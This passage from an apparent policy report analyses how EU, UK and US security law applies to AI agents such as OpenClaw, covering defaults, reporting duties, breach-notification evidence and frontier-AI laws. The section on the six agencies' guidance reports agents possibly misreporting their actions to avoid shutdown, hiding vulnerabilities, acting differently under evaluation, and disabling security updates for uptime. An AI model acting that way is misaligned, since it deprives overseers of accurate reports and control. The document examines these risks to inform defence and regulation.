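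Itemised rules often demand less of small firms. In New York, firms with fewer than 20 employees, or below certain revenue or asset thresholds, qualify for a limited exemption, according to the summary *NYDFS Cybersecurity Regulation*. They still need a second login factor, but only for higher-risk uses such as remote access. The EU regulation lets a business that is too small to carry out a control use a substitute that achieves the same purpose. This leniency makes sense on cost, but attackers who scan the internet for open gateways target firms regardless of revenue, and a small medical practice can hold thousands of patient records.

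### Flexibility against certainty

The best argument for an open standard is that it covers technology its drafters did not foresee. The GDPR could apply to OpenClaw without being amended. If signed plugins became normal practice next year, a regulator could treat them as part of the state of the art. In the meantime, guidance can supply the detail the standard leaves out, as the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance did in the Advanced case. The six agencies' advice on AI agents could play a similar role.

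However, operators may learn what the standard required only after they have broken it. The ICO published its decision on Advanced two years and seven months after the attack. It was fair to expect Advanced to know about second login factors by 2022, because the guidance was old and consistent. For AI agents, much of the guidance is new and some of it conflicts, so few operators could say today how many plugin scanners are "appropriate".

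An itemised rule gives firms a clear target, and a regulator can check compliance without waiting for a breach. But it does not necessarily take effect sooner. New York adopted its latest amendments in 2023, and the last of them took effect two years later. A firm may also do what the list requires and ignore a danger it leaves out, as the insurer with the unprotected token did.

In practice, drafters mix the two. The EU regulation requires a second login factor only "where appropriate", and a business that decides against a control of this kind must record its reasons. This requirement is less certain than the New York rule, but it gives inspectors a written record to check. New York likewise lets a firm's head of security give written approval for an equivalent to the second factor, according to The Art of Service's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.12*. Both arrangements suit organisations that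 have a head of security.

The current rules are therefore rather backwards. Banks and cloud providers get detailed lists, although they can afford specialists to interpret a vague standard. The dental practice would benefit most from being told to close the gateway and limit the key, but the rules only require its security to be "appropriate". A short certification scheme such as Cyber Essentials could supply the missing list if the certificate covers the systems that matter. Before the attack, Advanced's corporate network had the higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, but its health and care systems had no certificate.

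## Rules for those who make AI products

The dental practice can close its own gateway, but the maker can protect every customer at once, because every installation starts with the same settings. Suppose 100,000 people install an agent and one in ten changes the setting that controls who can connect. At least 90,000 gateways will stay open if they are open by default, compared with at most 10,000 if they are closed by default. The true share of owners who change the setting is unknown, and is probably higher among hobbyists than among dentists, but a closed default is safer as long as fewer than half change it.

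The preamble to the EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives two reasons for regulating makers: products have widespread weaknesses and patchy security updates, and users know too little to choose secure products or use them safely. The GDPR does not normally bind a project that only publishes software.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Act covers hardware and software that a business supplies in the EU and that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. An AI agent that someone downloads and runs counts as software. Its maker must assess its security risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable uses, and then meet the relevant items on a list of requirements.

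The Act requires a secure default configuration, unless the product is tailor-made for a business customer who agrees to something else. It doesn't define "secure", so this requirement is closer to an open standard of care than to an itemised rule. OpenClaw's ordinary installation would probably pass. Its Docker setup is harder to judge. The project could argue that Docker needs the wider setting, but an inspector could reply that a setup script can publish the Docker port to the owner's computer only.

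A product must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. The rule works well for a fault like the one in OpenClaw's token check, which a maker can repair before release, but badly for prompt injection, which is widely known and which nobody can fully repair. Read literally, the rule would ban any agent that reads strangers' email.

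The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 suggests a less drastic reading, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Makers do not have to eliminate all risk, but they must reduce it enough to meet the Act's requirements, and they cannot set that threshold by their own risk tolerance or costs. If the available measures are not enough, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, it might have to prevent a mail agent from sending messages without its owner's approval. The UK National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice on prompt injection, but a regulator could enforce the Act's requirements.

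Makers must also repair weaknesses without delay and supply free security updates. They must do this for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default and easy to switch off. This would help the owners who never installed OpenClaw's fixes. But automatic updates can also deliver a malicious version, as with tool servers, so the Act requires makers to distribute updates securely.

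Other items on the list require makers to protect stored data, for instance by encrypting it, and to limit their products to processing only the data that their purpose requires. An agent that keeps its owner's keys in a plain text file would probably not meet the first requirement. Encrypting the keys would protect them from a thief who copies the file, but not from one who controls the running agent, because the agent must be able to read them.

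The Act does not clearly cover plugins such as OpenClaw's skills. A maker must check the third-party components it builds into a product, and a skill that the user adds later may not count as one. But the maker must also consider foreseeable use, and OpenClaw's users will certainly install skills, so a regulator could reasonably ask why each new skill gets the agent's full authority.

### What applies in December 2026

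Most of these duties are not yet in force. The implementation timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives 11 December 2027 as the date of full application. Since 11 September 2026, however, makers have had to report two kinds of event: attackers exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and severe incidents that affect its security. The European Commission sets out the deadlines on a separate page:

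- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

Reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online platform. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the platform as open for submissions. The maker must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

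The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without permission. It would not cover a flaw that only researchers have tested, which is all that happened at Moltbook as far as anyone knows. The duty to report severe incidents is broader, because it includes events that could let malicious code into a product or its users' systems. A maker that discovered an intruder on its update server would probably have to report this even if no customer had yet suffered harm.

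The duty to report also covers products that were on the market before the Act, including those the maker no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. Makers don't have to search their old products for problems, but they must report any problems they learn about.

The design rules will apply to a product put on the market before 11 December 2027 only if the maker substantially modifies it after that date. A security fix does not normally count as a substantial modification, but a new feature can if it changes the product's purpose or increases the risk. Agents gain features so often that few will stay exempt for long. Orrick reports that even after a substantial modification, the Commission does not expect the maker to bring the whole product into compliance.

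A company can still sell an agent with an open gateway in the EU this month without breaking the Act's rule on defaults. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the agent, it must send a warning within 24 hours. Makers that break the design or reporting rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Free software and hosted services

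Whether the Act applies to OpenClaw depends more on how its project makes money than on what the agent can do. Free and open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use, change and pass on, falls under the full rules only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the software counts as commercial activity, and giving it away to earn money from something else can too. A company that offers a free programming agent to sell access to its model would therefore probably be a manufacturer under the Act.

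It is less clear whether donations and paid support make a project commercial. The preamble to the European Union regulation lists donations above a project's costs and support priced above cost as possible signs of commercial activity. The Commission's later guidance is more lenient. Orrick reports that, under this guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit even if donations exceed costs, unless people in effect have to donate to get the software. Merely offering separate paid support does not show that intention either. The guidance isn't binding, and a preamble only helps courts interpret the law, so a project that relies on either kind of income still faces some uncertainty.

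If nobody monetises OpenClaw, its project is not a manufacturer under the Act. It could still have lighter duties as an "open-source software steward", a company, foundation or other legal person that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The OpenClaw Foundation may fit this description, but an individual who publishes free software on their own does not.

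A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps develop. It does not have to supply secure defaults, so a widely used agent could keep an unsafe default indefinitely without breaking the Act, as long as its project stays non-commercial. The European Commission confirms that stewards cannot be fined. Their reporting duty has not started, because the article on stewards is not among those that took effect early. ENISA accordingly describes the reporting platform as open to stewards only "once applicable".

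The rules become stricter once a business builds the free software into its own product. A company that sold dentists a small computer with OpenClaw installed would be the manufacturer of the whole product. It would have to check OpenClaw's security, fix any weaknesses it found, report them to the project and share any code it wrote to fix them. This could improve the free version too, but only if enough such companies exist and the project accepts their changes.

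The Act mostly does not apply to marketplaces. Hosting software in an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it commercially, so ClawHub would not become responsible for a malicious skill just by listing it. The skill's publisher might be a hobbyist with no duties under the Act, or a criminal who ignores the Act.

The Act also leaves out most hosted services, which run on the supplier's computers instead of the customer's, so it would probably have covered neither Moltbook nor Drift. It does cover a remote service if the maker built the service for its product and the product cannot work without it, as when a phone app relies on its maker's database. The model behind OpenClaw usually belongs to another company, so OpenClaw's project would not have to secure that company's servers, even if the project were a manufacturer. Larger cloud suppliers have duties under NIS2 instead.

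### The UK's ban on shared default passwords

The UK took a narrower approach with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Since April 2024, rules under this Act have banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network, such as smart speakers and cameras, so each device must have its own password or one set by the user. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, although they can choose the period.

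This is an itemised rule in the sense used earlier. An inspector can check compliance by buying two cameras and comparing their passwords, without deciding what "secure" means. The rule already applies to makers, while the EU's broader rule on defaults won't apply for another year.

The ban would do little about the AI services described earlier. It applies to devices and the software that comes with them, so it covers a smart speaker with an AI assistant but not an agent that someone downloads onto a laptop. It also regulates only the passwords a product has. Ollama has no login switched on at all, and a device with the same fault might not break the rule. A similar rule for agents would have to require a login before the gateway accepts outside connections, as OpenClaw's software now does.

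### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act is the EU's most specific binding text on attacks against AI systems, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as "high-risk". These include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. An agent sold for ranking job applicants would normally be in this class, while the dental practice's mail assistant normally would not, even if the two had the same wrapper and the same weaknesses.

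High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change how they work. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material used to train a model;
- model poisoning, which does the same to a ready-made component;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks that extract confidential information.

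The list does not name prompt injection, but a regulator could treat it as an adversarial example because it is an input designed to make a model misbehave. The general duty to resist outside manipulation would cover it in any case.

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws.

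Some products will come under both Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid making companies prove the same thing twice, the European Union treats a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements as also meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. To qualify, the maker must show in its formal declaration that the system has the level of protection Article 15 demands. Its risk assessment must also take account of AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. The system must still meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. The Commission has indicated that it may publish more guidance on how the two laws fit together, which makers of agents could use.

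### Standards that supply the detail

Neither law specifies how to configure a gateway. EU product laws normally leave such details to technical standards. If the European Commission accepts a standard, a maker that follows it can presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker that doesn't must prove compliance another way. The Commission scheduled the first standards for the Cyber Resilience Act for the third quarter of 2026 and more for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full.

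In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI announced EN 304 223, a standard specifically for AI security. It grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice and sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement. It assigns separate duties to developers, to those who operate the system and to those who control its data. A company can adopt the standard now or require it in a contract, but its status as a European standard does not by itself make it a way to comply with either EU law.

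In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on two documents. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The other, proposed in August 2025, is a set of "control overlays", each of which selects and adapts security controls from NIST's catalogue for one kind of system. The proposal included overlays for single agents and for groups of agents.

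An overlay for single agents could be more useful to a small maker than either EU law, since it would turn "appropriate" security into specific controls. Private companies have to follow NIST's documents only if a contract or another law requires it. But federal agencies already have to use the catalogue of controls that the overlays draw on, so their purchasing could lead some companies to follow the overlays.

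### The six agencies' advice on agents

The fullest official advice on AI agents is the non-binding guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it makes no exception for free software or hosted services, and it addresses both makers and operators. The agencies divide the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

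| Risk group | The agencies' scenario | Some of their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments | Give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up, so an attacker who controls a scheduling add-on can reach customers' accounts | Check permission at every request, and keep agents separate from each other |
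| Behaviour | A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them | Hold requests to delete logs until a person has approved them |
| Structure | A planning fault overloads a group of linked agents, which then accept each other's false outputs and choose a malicious tool | Allow only approved tools and versions, and contain failures |
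| Accountability | Several agents share a decision about a payment, and nobody can tell which of them caused the mistake | Keep a single record of what the agents tell each other, and decide in advance who is responsible |

The first two groups largely match the leaked keys, excessive access and careless settings described earlier, while the behaviour group goes beyond them. The agencies write in the full text, on the website of the Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception. An agent might misreport what it has done to avoid being shut down, hide a vulnerability it has found, or behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation.

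People usually discuss such behaviour as part of catastrophic risk, but this guidance covers it alongside advice on stale permissions. The agencies do not describe particular incidents of deception, so the guidance is better evidence of what security officials worry about than of how often deception happens. Other sources offer some support for their concern, including audits in which reviewers judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating many situations as tests.

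One of the agencies' examples shows why the two subjects are hard to separate. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. The server would then have an ordinary misconfiguration that an attacker could exploit, though no person had chosen it and no attacker had caused it.

Many of the proposed controls work whatever causes an agent to misbehave. If an agent cannot alter its own logs, the record survives whether the agent is following a thief's orders, a hidden instruction or an unexpected plan of its own. Other controls address problems in the model's behaviour that a password on the gateway would not reveal, such as behaving well only during tests. The agencies advise developers to test agents under varied conditions and operators to look for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions.

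The agencies' advice to makers on defaults is more concrete than the Cyber Resilience Act. An agent should stop and refer the question to a person when it is uncertain. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also want makers to describe tools in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

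The agencies' strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether a simpler tool would do, or whether they could drop the task. The agencies recommend starting small and widening an agent's access gradually. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise organisations to prioritise containing damage over efficiency.

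Read plainly, the advice means that the dental practice should not connect its assistant to a mailbox of patient letters, even if it configures the gateway well. Many products on sale are built for this kind of work, and their makers have little commercial reason to discourage it. The practice would not break the law just by ignoring the advice, but a regulator could cite the advice after a breach, as the ICO cited older guidance against Advanced.

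## Whether legal duties get weaknesses fixed

The case for starting with security failures depends on legal duties leading people to fix them. Researchers have tested this mostly on ordinary websites, servers and company networks. Their results apply to AI agents only to the extent that an agent's open gateway or unpatched flaw resembles those in older systems. The evidence is strongest for small, specific faults that an outsider can detect, and much weaker for the effect of fines and for a company's overall security.

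### Letters about one setting

The most informative experiment concerns a setting in Google Analytics, a service that reports on a website's visitors. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found that 12.7% used the service without "IP anonymisation", a setting that makes Google remove the end of each visitor's internet address before storing it. German data-protection authorities held that the GDPR requires this setting, and a lower court had agreed. The problem suited an experiment because only the website's owner can turn the setting on, owners have no particular reason to leave it off, and a scanner can reliably detect when it is off.

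The researchers selected 4,754 of these websites, run by 4,594 owners, and looked up the contact details by hand. A control group of 600 websites received no message. In July 2019 the other owners got one that varied at random in three respects:

- **Medium:** an email or a letter.
- **Sender:** a private citizen, a university's computer science group or another university's law group.
- **Wording:** a warning that the fault harmed visitors' privacy, a warning that it broke the GDPR, or the GDPR warning plus the possible fines.

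Owners who had not fixed the fault got a reminder a month later. After about two months, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed it, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The rate was highest (76.3%) among owners who got letters from the law group mentioning fines, and lowest (33.9%) among those who got emails from the computer scientists mentioning only privacy.

| What varied | Version | Owners who fixed the fault |
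|---|---|---|
| Medium | Email | 49.1% |
| | Letter | 60.3% |
| Sender | Computer science group | 54.0% |
| | Private citizen | 56.1% |
| | Law group | 59.7% |
| Wording | Privacy | 45.3% |
| | GDPR | 58.1% |
| | GDPR and fines | 66.3% |
| No message | Control group | 9.2% |

The 42-point gap between the best and worst groups combines all three differences, but most of it comes from the wording. With the same medium and university group, replacing the privacy wording with the wording about fines raised the rate by 20 to 27 points. Sending a letter instead of an email, or using the law group instead of the computer scientists, added 4 to 12 points. These figures are rough because each combination covered only about 150 to 300 owners.

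Every reminder letter from the law group mentioned fines by mistake, even when the owner's original letter had not. This probably inflated the law group's results somewhat and made the wording look somewhat less important than it was. The basic pattern does not depend on the mistake, because the three wordings had already produced rates of 30.4%, 43.4% and 49.9% before any reminders went out.

The control group had the same legal duty as everyone else, and the GDPR had applied for over a year, yet fewer than one in ten of its members fixed the fault during the experiment. The law seems to have had little effect on these owners until someone told them they were breaking it. Pointing out the privacy problem raised the rate by 36 percentage points, citing the GDPR added another 13, and mentioning fines another 8.

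Owners' ignorance explains much of this. In a survey after the experiment, only 12.7% of owners said they had known that the option was off, and about a fifth had not known that their website used Google Analytics. Of the owners who fixed the fault, 36% did so by removing Google Analytics. Seven months later, only 3.5% of the repaired websites had the fault again.

None of the senders could fine anyone, so a regulator might have got an even better response. Owners in other countries might respond less, because in Germany a competitor can send a business a formal warning and charge it for the cost, and many website owners were already nervous about this.

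### Emails to 127,000 websites

In November 2021, Utz, Michels and colleagues tried a cheaper method, described in *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*. They sent automated emails in English to the operators of 127,172 websites hosted in the EU and left about 32,000 others as a control group. Some websites had privacy faults, such as no privacy policy or tracking cookies set without consent. Others had a security fault, an exposed Git repository. This folder stores successive versions of code, and a website can publish it by accident. The security fault is similar to the failures at AI services because the code may contain passwords or keys.

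The emails had little effect. A week later, about 9% of the notified websites with an exposed repository had fixed it, compared with 7% of the control group. Under 2% of the notified websites with a missing privacy policy had fixed that, compared with 1.4% of the control group. A major reason is that at least 44.5% of the websites in the notified group never received an email. Addresses that the researchers found on the websites worked for 87.8% of them, but guesses such as "info@" followed by the website's name worked for only 33.8%.

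People also seemed more willing to fix a security hole than a breach of privacy law. In a survey of 212 recipients, 91% of those with an exposed repository planned to make changes, compared with 65% of those with a privacy fault. A fifth of the privacy group thought the GDPR did not apply to them. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but recipients' email replies show a similar difference. In 45% of the conversations about exposed repositories, the recipient said they had already fixed the fault, compared with 14.5% of those about privacy.

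Half of the messages that Utz and colleagues sent warned of possible fines. The warning made no significant difference, even among websites where at least one email got through. Their messages about privacy faults explained that the fault broke the law even when they didn't mention fines, so the comparison tests only the extra effect of fines, not the larger effect of citing the law. Utz and colleagues contrast their result with the German experiment, but the disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because mentioning fines added 8 points in that experiment.

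A regulator would probably find it harder to locate the owners of open AI gateways than to word a warning to them. German law requires nearly every website to publish its owner's contact details, but a gateway on a rented server has no such page. As a rough estimate, if a regulator reached 55.5% of owners, 66.3% of those closed their gateways, and the owners it did not reach behaved like the German control group, about 41% of the gateways would get fixed. Even if every owner it reached complied, the total would be only about 60%.

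Internet providers and cloud companies can put more pressure on owners. Maass and colleagues cite research in which providers moved customers with infected devices onto a quarantine network until they dealt with the infection, which worked better than emailing them. A cloud company could similarly quarantine an open gateway on one of its servers, even if the owner hadn't read a warning.

### Deadlines for US agencies

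Some US government agencies have a stricter duty that includes deadlines. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a catalogue of "known exploited vulnerabilities", software flaws that attackers already use. CISA's Directive 22-01 required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, typically one week to six months away. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

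*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by the security company Bitsight to check how often organisations met these deadlines. The scans covered more than a million organisations, 35% of which had at least one of the listed flaws at some point in 2023. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a flaw on time, a difference that averaged about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

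It is unclear how much of the difference the directive caused. Edwards compared agencies with other organisations, not with their own record before 2021, and agencies may already have been quicker. Federal agencies tend to be large, and larger organisations in the same data fixed flaws faster. Edwards also suspects that CISA leaves flaws out of its catalogue if they are unlikely to affect agencies, so the catalogue may suit agencies' software and staff better than those of other organisations.

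The comparison could also understate the effect, because the catalogue is public and some companies may follow its deadlines voluntarily. Edwards found that organisations took just under six months to fix half of their listed flaws, but 621 days to fix half of their other flaws. Listed flaws tend to be more severe, which explains part of the difference, but organisations also fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were on the list. They may have been responding to the catalogue or to news of the same attacks.

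A better test would track agencies and similar organisations before and after the directive. State and local governments, which the directive does not cover, might be a reasonable comparison group. Edwards notes that they appear to fix flaws more slowly than federal agencies. That is consistent with the directive helping, but this comparison, too, only covers the period after the directive.

### Directive 26-04 and its three-day deadline

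On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) updated these rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. One of its reasons for demanding speed was that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and attackers' first use of the flaw. Under Directive 22-01, the deadline depended on the flaw. Now it also depends on where the affected machine is. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists four questions that an agency has to answer:

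1. Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

The agency has three days to fix a flaw if the machine can be reached from the internet, the flaw is in the catalogue, and an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control. It must also check whether someone has already broken in ("forensic triage"). Less urgent flaws have deadlines of up to 60 days, and some can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. An agency can change its deadline by reducing the danger, for example by taking the machine off the internet.

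Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timetable, so nobody knows yet how well it works. Wiley's alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and says the guidance does not cover flaws that have no fix. Agencies missed many one-week deadlines in the Bitsight results, which gives some reason to doubt that the timetable will work well. Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, cites Verizon figures showing that the overall share of vulnerabilities fully fixed fell in 2025, from 38% the year before.

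The three-day deadline could apply to an AI agent. Suppose an agency runs an OpenClaw gateway that is exposed to the internet and has the faulty token check described earlier. If attackers began to exploit the flaw automatically and CISA added it to the catalogue, the agency would have three days to install the fix. But CISA lists a flaw only if it has an official identifier, attackers are trying to exploit it and a remedy is available. A gateway left open by a careless setting would normally have no identifier, and prompt injection has no complete remedy.

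A less prominent part of the directive may be more useful for misconfigurations. Agencies must continuously identify and tag all their machines that can be reached from outside, and confirm their list of exposed addresses each quarter. Someone at the agency should then at least find out that a forgotten gateway exists, although the requirement does not close it.

### Laws that make companies disclose breaches

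Breach-notification laws work more indirectly. A company that has to tell customers and officials about a breach may try harder to avoid one, even though the laws do not require any particular security measure. All 50 US states adopted such laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that already had a law with states that did not.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used this variation and consumer reports made to the FTC since 2000 to estimate how individual provisions affect identity theft. The method, synthetic control, compares each state with a weighted mix of other states whose identity-theft rates followed a similar path before the state adopted a provision. Any gap that opens after adoption is an estimate of the provision's effect.

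| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | About −10% |
| The law also covers breaches of encrypted data | About −10% |
| Companies must notify the people affected (the basic duty) | −3% to −5% |
| People can sue | −3% to −5% |
| Companies must report even breaches they consider low-risk | About +5% |

The estimate for the basic duty is close to an older one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) also used FTC data and found a reduction of about 6.1%, according to Kesari.

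These benefits are real but modest, and they don't necessarily mean that companies became more secure. Someone who learns that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, which prevents fraud even if the company fixes nothing. Kesari concludes that the provisions with the largest effects are consistent with helping consumers limit the harm, while those meant to punish companies through bad publicity may backfire. The increase for low-risk breaches is harder to interpret, because extra notices might make people ignore the important ones or might prompt more people to check their accounts and report what they find.

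Studies that count breaches come closer to measuring whether weaknesses get fixed, but they contradict each other. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found that breaches fell significantly at companies after their states adopted breach notification laws. It also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. It calls its results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning they are precise enough to rule out more than a small effect.

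Both studies compared changes across states as the laws came in, so the general method does not explain the disagreement. Part of the explanation may be that a notification law changes which breaches become public. If companies suffer fewer breaches but disclose more of them, the recorded number could stay the same. Identity-theft reports avoid this problem, which is one reason to give Kesari's estimates more weight, even though they measure harm to consumers and not the security of companies' systems.

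The usual explanation for why companies would respond, that they fear losing customers, is also in doubt. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested it using a 2014 breach at Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores, in which thieves used a supplier's stolen login to take 56 million card numbers. The study compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 that were farther away. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more where they could easily switch to Lowe's. The study found no sign of this in the weeks after the news broke.

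The result is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but the data are also consistent with a relative fall of more than 10%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also miss a loss that affected all the stores equally.

Investors may put more pressure on companies than shoppers do. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) cites a study of 202 severe American breaches, after which the companies generally faced higher financing costs. The paper argues that the GDPR's notification duty improves security, but concedes that the duty's effect is hard to separate from that of the GDPR as a whole. The GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day, so researchers cannot compare early and late adopters as they can in the United States.

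None of these studies measures what companies do after a regulator fines them or one of their competitors. The notification experiments tested messages that mentioned fines, with mixed results, and federal agencies faced no penalties under Directive 22-01. The evidence supports telling people about specific faults, and perhaps requiring organisations to report to an authority, more than it supports large fines after a breach.

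### Meeting the rule and staying insecure

Thaw's *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* describes breach-notification laws as a major driver of data-protection efforts in American organisations. But effort can be misdirected, and a common objection to security rules is that companies will meet the listed requirements and still be insecure.

Some evidence suggests that legal pressure can prompt changes without fully fixing the problem. Every owner who switched on IP anonymisation satisfied the authorities on that point, but Maass and colleagues acknowledge that the setting does little for privacy in practice. In May 2021 the Austrian campaign group noyb wrote to more than 500 companies about unlawful cookie notices before filing complaints with regulators. According to Utz and colleagues, the companies fixed 42% of the individual violations within 30 days, but 82% of companies still had at least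 one problem.

How easily a company can fake compliance depends on what the inspector checks. To find websites without a privacy policy, Utz and colleagues had a scanner look for a link to one. They did not check whether the linked page contained the information the GDPR requires, so an owner could have passed with an almost empty page. To find exposed Git repositories, the scanner requested particular files, much as an attacker would. An honest owner could pass only by removing the files or making them unreachable, either of which would fix the weakness.

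An outside test also catches honest mistakes. Many owners who were warned about an exposed repository opened the folder in a browser, saw a "Forbidden" page and concluded that the warning was wrong. The website did not list the folder's contents, but anyone who knew the files' names could still download them. If these owners had reported on their own security, they would have said in good faith that the files were protected.

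For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a duty not to leave a gateway open to the internet without a login. A regulator could test this by trying to connect, without reading the company's security policy or relying on what the company reports. A company could cheat by blocking only the regulator's scanner. The scanner in the Utz study identified itself to every website it visited, which would make it easy to block, so a regulator would do better to use addresses that operators don't recognise.

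The reply works only for weaknesses that are visible from outside. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in CISA's catalogue this way, and even a perfect scan of the dental practice's gateway would not show that its assistant has a key to every mailbox or runs an unchecked plugin. Someone has to inspect the system or read its records to find those problems, and the practice has more opportunity to present that evidence favourably. A narrow duty could make security worse if the practice spent its limited time on the one thing the regulator can see. This is a reason to add narrow duties to an open standard like Article 32 instead of replacing it, so that a regulator can still act against a practice that closes its gateway but gives its assistant far too much access.

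## How laws on catastrophic AI risk work, and what they would catch

Laws on catastrophic AI risk contain few duties that a regulator can test directly, as it can test whether a gateway is open by trying to connect to it. California, New York and Illinois mainly require the developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a written account of how they manage catastrophic risk, and to report certain incidents. The EU asks for more through the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code spells out binding duties in the AI Act, so a developer that doesn't sign has to meet those duties some other way.

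### Which companies and which harms

The three state laws share most of their definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations that makes a company a frontier developer. Later training counts towards the total. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good results, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the company becomes a frontier developer. The EU sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and has no revenue test, while the states use a $500 million revenue threshold to define "large" developers.

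Computing power is a rough guide to danger, and in SB 53 the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The law requires a state department to recommend any changes to its definitions by 1 January 2027, but leaves the changes to legislators (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's new office can add reporting and publication requirements on its own. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's law, unlike California's, exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

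Illinois defines catastrophic risk the same way California and New York do. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would fall below the $1 billion threshold, even though victims would lose $2 billion in total. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, as in every agent, unless the model materially contributed to the harm. If a thief copied a key from an agent's configuration file and used it to cause a disaster, the model would probably have contributed nothing.

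The EU code, which has no casualty figure, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

### Rules that developers write themselves

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer must cover in a published "frontier AI framework". They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions for a model that reaches them, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer sets the thresholds and decides which precautions are enough. The state can penalise the developer for breaking its own framework.

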